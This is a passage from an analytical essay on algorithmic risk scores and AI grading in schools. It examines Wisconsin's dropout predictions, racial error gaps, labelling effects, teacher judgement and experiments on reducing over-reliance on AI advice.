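The study's results are consistent with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit, so The Markup's summary of "no effect" goes too far. A gain of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate also depended on which students the researchers included. It was 2 points when they included students up to two points from the line, and 6 points when they included only those within half a point.

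The method can detect only what changes at the line. If a counsellor ignored the labels and helped everyone with a worrying score, students scoring 75.4 and 75.6 would have received the same help, and the estimate would be close to zero even if the system had been very useful.

The results show that successful help can't explain most of the false alarms. Even if the label had raised every high-risk student's chance of graduating by 12 percentage points, about 58% of them would have graduated without the label.

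### Predicting from the school alone

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data on students, schools and districts, and another on school and district data alone, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then used each model to select the 11% with the highest predicted risk from about 40,000 students who weren't in the training data.

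Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters, because a programme that raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 points would give the state the same number of extra graduates whether students start at 61% or 68%.

That conclusion depends on how the programme works. Suppose it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so. There are 39 such students in every 100 picked by the full model and 32 in every 100 picked by the school-level model, so the number of extra graduates would be about 22% higher with the full model. But the students picked by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, and may have been easier to help.

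The main drawback of the school-level approach is that it misses struggling students at successful schools. The full model gave about 10% of the students in the test less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-level model didn't select them. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them.

The two approaches also suit different decisions. A counsellor can't use her school's high risk rating to tell new ninth-graders apart. But school-level ratings might be very useful to a state deciding where to send money, since five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Over two-thirds of the students at those schools are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. School-level data can also point to remedies such as smaller classes, which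 no school can give to one student at a time. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the same may not hold in places with a different geography, such as New York City.

### The state's response

When The Markup asked about the system, the department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that it was racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she wrote, adding that the department needed such tools because the education system was systemically racist. She later accused the reporters of fundamentally misunderstanding how the system worked, without saying what they had misunderstood. The department told PBS Wisconsin that it wished it didn't need a label, but said schools had to identify students to help them.

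This reply is partly right, because a tool that hid the difference in graduation rates would also hide which students schools were failing. But it doesn't explain why a score of 60 should mean something different for White students, or why the guide for schools left out race.

Students generally didn't know the scores existed, so they couldn't object to them. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at Cudahy High School, learned about the system from a reporter. Townsend thought the state should use such predictions to improve schools in the highest-risk areas, including the ones she had attended in Milwaukee, instead of labelling students. Perdomo and colleagues make a similar proposal.

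The use of race also raised a legal question. García Mathewson reports in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said American governments may consider race only in a way that is "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is plausibly such an interest, but the case for using race is weaker if nobody can show that the labels prevented any. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data where they would serve the purpose. That would remove race from individual records but not from the predictions, because the school-level model in the Wisconsin study used the racial make-up of schools and districts.

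In October 2023, six months after The Markup's article, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) wrote to district administrators that it was pausing its dropout predictions and its separate college-readiness predictions. It said it wanted to explore data tools to meet the current needs of staff and students, and didn't mention race or accuracy. Schools lost access to the scores on 12 October. In August 2026, the department's page still carried the notice, which said that the department was evaluating the systems' future and that schools should use local data in the meantime.

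Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. This is weak evidence about whether schools are worse off without the predictions, because most of those graduates started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still look up their scores. The first class to start high school after the pause is due to graduate in 2028.

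### Predicting who finishes college

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among American college students. They used a national survey that had followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. Using data on those who went on to four-year colleges, they trained four common types of model to predict who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The models used 27 inputs, including grades, family background and features of the high school, and were right 77% of the time on average.

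Gándara and colleagues count success as the "positive" outcome, so their false negatives are false positives in the terms used for early warning systems. The table uses those terms and gives the results for one of the four models. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Group | Completed a degree | Completers predicted to fail (false-positive rate) | Non-completers predicted to succeed (false-negative rate) | Share of predicted failures who completed |
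|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 47% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 37% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 34% |

Among students who completed a degree, the tool was more likely to predict failure for Black and Hispanic students than for White and Asian students. Among those who didn't, it was much more likely to predict success for White and Asian students. Yet its predictions of failure were wrong 26% of the time for Black students, compared with 47% for White students. As in Wisconsin, the tool flagged a larger share of the Black students who would succeed, but its warnings about White students were less reliable.

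Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models made more errors about Black and Hispanic students, but their own figures don't support this for errors overall. Overestimates and underestimates together total about 27% for White students, 25% for Black students, and 24% for Asian and Hispanic students. The kind of error differed by group, with the models more often overestimating White and Asian students' chances of success and underestimating those of Black and Hispanic students.

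Removing race from the inputs would probably have changed little, because other inputs, such as family income and the student's school, carry much of the same information. Gándara and colleagues cite a study at a large research university in which the racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model used race. They also cite a study at Virginia's community colleges in which leaving out characteristics such as race changed accuracy by less than 1%.

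They also tried four techniques for making the predictions fairer. One gave extra weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups during training, and it made little difference. Building a fairness requirement into the training worked better, and the most effective version reduced the gaps for both Black and Hispanic students while lowering accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. But no technique removed the gaps on every measure. Under one of their measures, a model is fair only if it predicts success for the same share of every group. When completion rates differ between groups, a model can meet this standard and also have equal error rates only if its predictions are no better than chance.

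These models come from researchers, not from a company that sells to colleges, and the students would now be about 40. A college therefore can't use the results to estimate how large the gaps are in its own software, though they suggest what to look for.

Gándara and colleagues point out that the consequences depend on how a college uses the predictions. If it rejected every applicant predicted to fail, it would turn away 19% of the Black students who would have completed a degree and 12% of the White ones. If it instead offered extra advising to everyone predicted to fail, it would miss 65% of the White students who were going to leave without a degree and 33% of the Black ones.

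## What misplaced trust does to students

A wrong prediction harms a student only when someone relies on it, and the harm depends on what that person does or fails to do. A college might reject a capable applicant, or a school might fail to phone a struggling pupil. These students lose different things, and proving each loss requires different evidence.

### Four harms

| Harm | Example | What would show it |
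|---|---|---|
| Help withheld | A struggling pupil has no flag, so nobody offers a tutor | Staff would have helped without the tool, and the help works |
| Lowered expectations | A teacher gives a capable pupil easier work because of a flag | The pupil does worse than similar pupils without a flag |
| An unearned grade or placement | A good essay keeps an AI mark that is too low | Independent markers agree on a higher mark |
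| Loss of standing | A panel believes a detector score over the student's account | The panel would have believed the account without the score, and the score was too weak to justify the change |

The number of students a tool misses can overstate the harm done by trusting it, because schools would have missed some of them anyway and extra help doesn't always work. The early warning system at the hypothetical school missed 30 students who didn't graduate. Suppose counsellors would have found 10 of them unaided but stopped looking once they had the tool, and that tutoring enables one in five such students to graduate. Misplaced trust then kept two of the 30 from graduating. The loss is more direct when funding depends on the label, as in Nevada, where schools lost funding for pupils who no longer counted as at risk.

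A wrong grade is the easiest of the four to prove, because someone can mark the work again. If the grade is too high, though, the student has no reason to complain and may go without help. A wrong placement is harder to prove, because a student kept out of a course never gets the chance to show she would have passed it.

### When a student's word counts for less

In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for one kind of lost standing, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of raping a white woman, can't have caused her injuries, because her attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury hears this and still doesn't believe him. On Fricker's account, the jury wrongs him as someone who knows what happened,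 in addition to convicting him.

Fricker counts mistaken disbelief as a testimonial injustice only when prejudice causes it. She imagines a philosopher who searches carelessly online, takes a fellow ethicist for a medic, and discounts his views on ethics. She argues that this is a stupid mistake but not a testimonial injustice. In the cases she cares about most, the prejudice concerns a social identity such as race or sex and follows people into many parts of their lives. She calls narrower cases incidental. For example, journal referees with a dogmatic dislike of a research method do a testimonial injustice to the scientists who use it.

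Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a case at an English university in which a non-native English speaker told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The student ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

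Whether the panel was prejudiced depends on how it would have treated a native speaker with the same score and explanation. If it would have treated both students alike, it trusted the software too much but wasn't prejudiced against this student's identity. Hummel (2026) makes the same point about medicine in *Privilege Under Review*. If doctors discount what patients tell them because of automation bias, that may be a serious error, but without prejudice it isn't clearly an injustice of Fricker's kind. Hummel adds that a tool is sometimes more accurate than the person it contradicts, and then believing the person less may be correct.

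Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, takes the opposite view. Her example is Kathryn, an American patient. In 2020, a hospital discharged Kathryn while she was still unwell, because software had given her a high risk score for misusing opioids. She knew she had never misused them, but she couldn't get anyone to take her word over the score. Pozzi argues that doctors treat such scores as a sign of whether a patient is trustworthy. She also thinks the injustice is built into the institution, because doctors can't easily ignore a score and risk legal action if they prescribe too freely. Some inputs, such as criminal records, make high scores more likely for groups that already face disbelief. Critics objected that doctors also disbelieve patients without software, and that automation bias was the real problem, as Pozzi acknowledges in a later reply.

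Fricker's argument is more compatible with Pozzi's view than it first seems. Believing a machine too much is an excess of credibility, which Fricker says doesn't normally wrong anyone, because a hearer can usually believe one speaker more without believing another less. (The philosopher José Medina has tried to widen the definition of testimonial injustice to include excess, according to *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice* (2024).) But Fricker also describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between two people's words. A misconduct hearing has the same structure when the only evidence is a detector score and the student's denial, since the panel can't believe the score more without believing the student less.

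The concept therefore fits a panel that is more willing to believe the score when the student is foreign. It may also fit, as an incidental case, a panel so attached to numbers that no drafts or notes could change its mind, since that resembles the referees' dogmatism. It doesn't fit a panel that weighs the drafts fairly and reaches the wrong answer. Researchers could tell these panels apart by giving them the same score and explanation under different names, or with and without drafts.

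What the student can know also matters. She knows how she wrote her essay, so her account is evidence, although a guilty student would have a reason to lie. She has no such direct knowledge of whether she will graduate in four years, so a counsellor who trusts a good prediction over her confidence isn't treating her as a liar. None of this limits her right to object, because a hearing that ignores her evidence is unfair even if nobody on the panel is prejudiced.

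### Whether labels change outcomes

The classic evidence that a false label can affect a child comes from an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. Learning Spy's *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations* describes how the researchers gave pupils a disguised IQ test and told teachers that about a fifth of the pupils were likely to make unusual progress that year. The researchers had actually picked those pupils at random. When they retested everyone at the end of the study, the named pupils had gained more than the others.

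Researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Rosenthal found no effect when he tried at a different school, and only slightly over a third of replications have found one, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). If the effect were strong and appeared everywhere, more of them would have found it. The share is still higher than the roughly one in 20 that would reach statistical significance by chance if expectations never mattered, though researchers may have left some failures unpublished.

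Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research on teacher expectations in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*. They concluded that expectations affect pupils, but the effects are typically small and may be more likely to fade than to build up. Teachers' expectations predict results, perhaps mostly because they are accurate. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, describes the effects as "typically small but occasionally large".

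This is only partly reassuring about wrong flags. A teacher who forms an expectation from a pupil's work will usually be about right, but one who relies on a false alarm instead will be misled. Jussim and Harber also leave open the possibility of powerful effects among students from stigmatised groups, and in Wisconsin the false alarms fell disproportionately on Black students. Rosenthal and Jacobson's false label was flattering, so their result can't show how much harm a false warning does. A warning could do harm because the teacher might give her time to other students, or because the pupil might notice that she expects little, as Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* explains.

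#### Test labels in Massachusetts

Labels can also affect students who see them. In Massachusetts, students who took the state maths test received a report with their score, a margin of error and one of four labels: Warning (or Failing), Needs Improvement, Proficient or Advanced. A reported score of 258 was labelled Proficient, and 260 was labelled Advanced. The label added no information to the score, so a student near a cutoff who read the whole report had no reason to care which label she received.

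Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, tested whether students responded to labels that had no official consequences for them. Like the Wisconsin researchers, they compared students just above and just below each cutoff. They studied low-income students in 22 urban districts and checked whether each had enrolled in college within a year of their class's scheduled high school graduation. The state didn't send the labels to colleges, and the study excluded students for whom an Advanced label could have meant a state scholarship.

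| Test | Labels compared | Effect of the better label on college enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 | Needs Improvement or Warning | +2.1 percentage points (p = 0.056) |
| Grade 8 | Proficient or Needs Improvement | None detected |
| Grade 8 | Advanced or Proficient | None detected |
| Grade 10 | Proficient or Needs Improvement | None detected |
| Grade 10 | Advanced or Proficient | +5.1 percentage points (p = 0.024) |

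Fewer than 60% of the students near the Advanced line in grade 10 went to college, so 5 points is a substantial effect for one word on a report. But it is the largest of five estimates, and if no label had any effect, the lowest of five independent p-values would be 0.024 or less about 11% of the time.

The evidence is stronger for students who had said, just before the grade 10 test, that they didn't plan to attend a four-year college. Among them, the Advanced label raised enrolment from about 39% to 49% (p = 0.010), while students who already had such plans didn't respond. Papay and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because people with firm beliefs about themselves have less reason to revise them. The estimate also stayed large when they varied how many students they included on each side of the line.

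Comparing students on either side of a line can't show whether the better label encouraged some or the worse label discouraged others. Papay and colleagues looked for a hint in students' earlier results. At the bottom of the grade 8 scale, the label made a difference only to students who had previously done better than Warning, which suggests that the bad label discouraged them. At the top, good labels seemed to encourage students. Parents and teachers may also have reacted to the labels. But teachers were unlikely to know which students had no college plans, so their reactions alone probably don't explain why the effect was concentrated among those students.

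These scores were calculated correctly, but students just below the cutoff were harmed because people treated their scores as fundamentally different from nearly identical ones just above it. Any tool with a threshold encourages this. Wisconsin's dropout labels, which students generally never saw, had a much less certain effect on graduation.

### How a label can seem to confirm itself

If a label changes how a school treats a pupil, the pupil's later results are no longer an independent check on the label. Suppose a school flags 100 pupils, 40 of whom would fail maths whatever the school did. It moves all 100 to a slower class that covers less of the syllabus, and 15 of the other 60 fail as a result. Anyone who checks the flags against the school's records will now find 55 failures, a precision of 55% instead of 40%, and a model trained on those records will give similar pupils higher risk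 scores next year.

When a school responds to a flag with successful tutoring, the tool looks less precise than it is, while a harmful response makes it look more precise. A school that judges tools only by how often their flags come true could therefore keep the most harmful one.

Acting on a label can also keep a school from finding out that the label is wrong. Many American community colleges use a test to decide whether new students can start college-level courses or must first take remedial ones, which cost tuition but don't count towards a degree. If the test wrongly sends a student to a remedial course, the college has no record of how she would have done in the college-level course. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

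*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) could measure the effect of missing evidence because the experiment put students into college-level courses that the test would have kept them out of. Using only the students whom a college had already let in nearly doubled the error in predicting performance in English, but made almost no difference in maths.

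These studies document parts of a self-confirming process in real schools and colleges, but none traces a wrong label from a school's decision to a student's worse results and then into the data behind the next prediction. Wisconsin retrained its models each year on recent cohorts, so such a loop was possible there. But it would have required the high-risk label to lower graduation rates, and the best estimate is that the label raised them.

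### What the scores should be compared with

A tool that misses capable students is unfair to them, but dropping it helps only if its replacement misses fewer. The usual alternative is teachers' judgement, and a large Florida school district provides a good test of how many children teachers can miss.

The district's gifted programme required an IQ of at least 130, or 116 for pupils who came from low-income families or were still learning English. Before 2005, the district normally considered a child only if a teacher or parent nominated them. It then began giving every second-grader a nonverbal reasoning test that took less than an hour, and high scorers could then take a full IQ test. The IQ thresholds stayed the same.

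*Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compares third-graders from the two years before the change with those from the two years after. The last column of the table shows the results adjusted for longer-term trends.

| Pupils | In the programme, 2004–05 | In the programme, 2006–07 | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | +174% |
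| All others | 5.1% | 6.6% | +11% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +12% |

The increases of 11% and 12% could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. At similar schools elsewhere in Florida, the share of gifted pupils barely changed over the same years. Among the newly identified children who qualified under the lower threshold, a fifth had an IQ of 130 or more and would have met the ordinary standard. When the district ran short of money, it cut funding for IQ tests and later suspended the screening. By 2011 the share of gifted third-graders had fallen back to where it started.

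This is strong evidence that the referral system produced biased results, but not that teachers were prejudiced. Parents made referrals too, and those who could afford a private IQ test could skip the queue. Language was probably a barrier, since only about 30% of the newly identified pupils had parents who spoke English as their main language. Card and Giuliano also list girls among the overlooked, but that difference could be due to chance.

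The results also help explain how teachers can miss these children even though, as Jussim and Harber found, teachers are generally accurate. Among disadvantaged pupils, those found only by the screening had about the same IQs as those teachers or parents would have put forward anyway, but they scored lower on the state's reading and maths tests. Teachers and parents seem to have noticed achievement but missed ability that hadn't yet led to it. A teacher could therefore predict such a child's grades quite well without ever considering the child for the gifted programme.

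Even with screening, parents and teachers still had a say after the IQ test. Among pupils with a qualifying IQ, about 67% of those who were disadvantaged were in the programme by the end of third grade, compared with 86% of the others. Teachers' ratings could explain some of that gap, as could delays or families turning down a place.

#### An algorithm in place of a test

The community-college experiment compared the algorithm with scores on the standard test that seven colleges in New York State had been using to place students. Bergman and colleagues built models that predicted each student's chance of passing the college-level course from high-school grades, class rank, time since leaving school and, at most of the colleges, the test results. They then randomly assigned 12,526 students to one system or the other.

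In maths, the algorithm moved 15% of students to a higher placement and 8% to a lower one. In English, it moved 49% up and 6% down. First-term enrolment in college-level courses rose by less, 2.6 percentage points in maths and 13.6 in English, because not everyone took the course they were eligible for. On average, students earned 0.56 more college credits and attempted 1.1 fewer remedial ones, and pass rates didn't fall.

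The algorithm put more students into college-level courses than the test did, in every group that Bergman and colleagues examined. Black students gained more than White students in English, but Hispanic students gained less than White students in maths, so the algorithm didn't narrow every gap. It was still fairer by one important standard, because among students who would do equally well in a college-level course, the test held back several under-represented groups far more than the algorithm did.

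Some of this came from human choices. Each college set its own threshold, and the colleges chose to hold pass rates steady and let more students in. With stricter thresholds, the same models could have kept students out. Bergman and colleagues also estimate that only 10% of students benefit from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English, so a college could have helped many students by sending fewer to remedial courses, with or without an algorithm. But the algorithm was better at choosing. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted passed more often than those whom only the test would have admitted, by 10 points in maths and 12 in English.

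High-school grades are largely teachers' judgements, made by many people over several years. The algorithm used these grades and the test did not, so the algorithm's success does not show that software is better than teachers.

#### When trusting teachers would be less fair

Replacing scores with teachers' judgement is most likely to be unfair when a child's chance depends on an adult noticing them or asking on their behalf. Quiet pupils, pupils with ordinary grades and pupils whose parents don't know the programme exists do worse under such a system. A score that covers everyone gives them a chance, even if it is far from perfect. In Florida, the screening test could only add candidates. A child who did badly on it could still get in through a teacher or parent, so its false negatives left nobody worse off than before. If the district had made the test the only way in, some children whom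 teachers used to find would have lost their places.

Staff judgement should count for more when a score leads to a penalty and staff know something that is missing from the data. A teacher who knows that a boy missed six weeks with a broken leg should be able to keep him in his maths class whatever his risk score. Ignoring her would be less fair than trusting her, even if she overlooks gifted children.

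Teachers' biases also vary from one task to another. In the German experiment with fictional profiles, pupils with Turkish names did slightly better than those with German names, which is hard to explain by a general prejudice against minorities. Goulas and colleagues designed their registered trial to compare biases directly with and without software. They planned for 3,000 teachers to mark real pupils' work under randomly assigned names, a third of them without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. If the gap in marks between names shrinks with the fair assistant and grows with the harsh one, a school that wants to treat pupils equally would need to know which kind of assistant it has bought.

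## Whether human review and other safeguards catch the errors

Schools usually answer worries about wrong scores by promising that a person makes the final decision. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a high-school engineering teacher compares AI grading to having a new teaching assistant and adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek grading experiment, calls this promise "the standard reassurance" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026).

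For the promise to protect students, the reviewer needs four things:

- She can detect the error. This takes evidence that doesn't come from the software, such as the pupil's essay or the reason for an absence.
- She has time to look. Five minutes on each of 150 pupils adds up to more than 12 hours.
- She has the authority to overrule the output. Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, argued that teachers should be able to change or override an AI's recommendations before students receive them.
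- Overruling costs her no more than agreeing. Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a "mandatory" label, but not to follow one.

A shortage of any one of these limits what the others can achieve:

share of errors corrected = share of outputs checked × share of errors noticed when checked × share of noticed errors overruled

Suppose a teacher checks half the outputs, notices 60% of the errors in them, and overrules 80% of the errors she notices. She would correct 24% of all the errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). If she had time to check every output, she would still correct only 48%. Most experiments on remedies have tested ways to help people notice errors, without changing the time or authority they have or the penalties they face.

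### Deciding before seeing the advice

A teacher who marks an essay before looking at the AI's mark can compare the two. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with less. Some decided first and could then revise their answer, some had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and some waited 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI misjudged the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

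| Share of answers | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: worker removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: worker removed the one the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong advice lowered workers' success at finding the right ingredient by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. But forcing made no detectable difference to how often workers copied the AI's whole wrong answer (26% with forcing, 30% without). It also didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, so workers seem to have lost about as much by doubting good advice as they gained by doubting bad advice. The three forms of forcing worked about equally well, so these results give no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay.

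Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, tested whether people make smaller errors when they decide before seeing an AI's prediction. In the study, 59 education students training to teach each predicted 25 students' final grades from eight facts, such as earlier grades, absences and study time. Half saw the AI's prediction first, and half saw it after making their own, which they could then revise. The order made no detectable difference to the size of their errors (estimate −0.04, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.13).

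When the trainees disagreed with the AI, their average error was lower if they had decided first (0.82) than if they hadn't (0.99), but the difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the trainees followed wrong predictions, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first reduces over-reliance.

Deciding first made the trainees less confident. The researchers' own model suggests this would have done little harm on average, though they treat it as a drawback, because two opposing associations between confidence and error nearly cancel. Confidence is directly associated with larger errors (0.562), and indirectly with smaller ones because confident people trusted the AI more and trust was associated with smaller errors (0.686 × −0.599 = −0.411).

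*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forms of forcing didn't reduce the influence of biased AI advice. Forcing may work better when the software applies it selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that making people pause when their trust in the AI was high improved their decisions. To do the same, a grading tool would need a way to measure its user's trust.

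If a teacher marks every essay before seeing the AI's mark, the AI saves her no marking time. She could instead do this for a random sample and compare the two sets of marks to judge how far to trust the AI on the other essays.

### Explanations and familiar measures

An explanation is most useful when it makes an output quick to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five experiments with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task. A teacher can verify in seconds a grading tool's claim that an essay never mentions the second source, but she has to read the essay to verify that its argument lacks coherence. The written explanations that Chen and colleagues gave tutors seem to have been the less useful kind, since they made the AI's labels more persuasive whether the labels were right or wrong.

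Designers can also try to make predictions understandable by basing them on measures people recognise. Tang and Bosch (2025), in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, tested this with 179 American college students, who predicted whether other students had passed or failed. The participants could accept or reject predictions from models, each about 70% to 75% accurate.

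Experts had created the measures behind some models, such as the number of test scores above the class average. Two programs had generated the others. Featuretools produced fairly recognisable measures, such as a running count of assignments. TSFRESH produced obscure ones, such as the correlation of a line drawn through average numbers of mouse clicks. The table shows the average number of mistakes per participant:

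| Source of the measures | Accepted a wrong prediction | Rejected a correct prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.41 | 0.88 | 3.29 |
| Featuretools | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| TSFRESH | 1.81 | 3.42 | 5.23 |

Students accepted more wrong predictions when experts had made the measures than when TSFRESH had, which is the over-reliance the paper's title refers to. But with the expert measures they also rejected far fewer correct predictions and made the fewest mistakes overall. A school that chose the more obscure TSFRESH measures to keep its staff sceptical would probably make worse decisions.

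It is unclear how serious the students' over-reliance was. Tang and Bosch report that 9 of 36 predictions were wrong. By that count, students accepted 27% of the wrong predictions based on experts' measures. However, the average numbers of right and wrong decisions add up to only 12 for each kind of measure. If a quarter of those 12 predictions were wrong, students accepted about 80% of the wrong ones.

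### Confidence figures, warnings and lessons

Showing users how confident the software is may not be an effective remedy. When Buçinca and colleagues told some workers how confident the AI was in its doubtful suggestions, those workers did no better than workers who saw only an explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such remedies, also lists displayed uncertainty as having no effect, but rates cognitive forcing as positive. Expressing uncertainty in words may sometimes work better than using numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing.

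General warnings to be sceptical of AI can backfire. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Such warnings didn't improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from their research centre. Paying people for accuracy helped only partly in another experiment, where the AI was usually wrong. It raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people with no AI reached 27%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

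Schools are more likely to offer training. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a brief form of it in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 final-year school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong.

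Students who had read the longer text adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the other students. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. But the longer text made students reject more correct answers, 36.8% compared with 19.1%. So it appears to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

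Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. A reviewer who correctly distrusts an AI mark can likewise replace it with another wrong one. Students who took longer over answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were wrong or correct, so the extra time may not have made students better at telling them apart.

Longer, more practical training looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop where they practised checking a chatbot's answers and revising their questions. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot and could use questions the researchers had written. Some of these questions left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

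Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. When they used a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They used almost as many of the good questions as the others did, which suggests that they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than two days.

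### What researchers have tried with teachers

None of these experiments tested a remedy on practising teachers:

| Remedy | Participants | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | 199 online workers | Less on one part of the task, no detectable change on the whole |
| Deciding first | 59 trainee teachers | Not reported |
| Written explanations | 47 tutors and 48 laypeople | More |
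| Displayed confidence | Online workers | No detectable change |
| Measures made by experts | 179 college students | More than with obscure measures |
| Four-minute text about AI | 36 school students | No detectable change |
| Two-hour workshop | 116 school pupils | Not measured directly |

The German follow-up comes closest to an exception. Teachers in that study graded fictional pupils before seeing the platform's report, but there was no comparison group that saw the report first.

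The trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in 2025 should help fill this gap. They planned to divide about 1,500 teachers into three equal groups. One would grade without AI, one would see a suggested grade, and one would see the same grade with details of the task and a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggested grades would be wrong. The group without AI would provide a comparison that the Greek experiment lacked. Data collection was due to end by January 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

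### Checks that institutions can run

Institutions can also look for errors instead of relying on each teacher to notice them. The most direct way is a local accuracy audit, in which staff judge a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output and then compare their judgments with it. In *Automated Grading with AI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) tested two widely used grading tools and found that identical work could receive different grades. The tools also tended to give more credit for copying their suggested wording than for an independent revision with the same content. A teacher who saw only one grade for each essay would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

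An audit's sample size determines what it can find. If a tool makes errors at a rate p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a clean sample of 60 essays is good evidence that the error rate is below about 5%. Rarer faults are easily missed. The fault in Massachusetts affected fewer than one essay in 500, and a sample of 60 would have missed it about 89% of the time. If only 20 of the 60 essays were by non-native speakers, the error rate for that group could still be almost 14% by the same 5% standard.

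An audit of an early warning system also has to include students without flags, because otherwise nobody is likely to look for those the system should have flagged. The school has to wait for the outcomes, or at least for the next set of grades, before it can check the predictions.

A second safeguard is to forbid staff from acting on an output alone. Australian Catholic University found that this protects students only if staff obey the rule. Staff can also comply on paper by adding evidence that depends on the same output. For example, a panel that knows Turnitin has flagged an essay may find its prose suspiciously smooth. A stricter rule would require the panel to state its case without mentioning the score, which would expose any case that rested entirely on it.

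Appeals can correct errors that get past both safeguards if the institution has to justify the output, rather than the student having to disprove it. The institution would have to disclose the data it used, the tool's error rate for similar work, and the other evidence. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, which did not happen at Adelphi. Appeals can't replace audits, because students won't contest errors they don't notice or errors that favour them.

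### When a score counts as a decision

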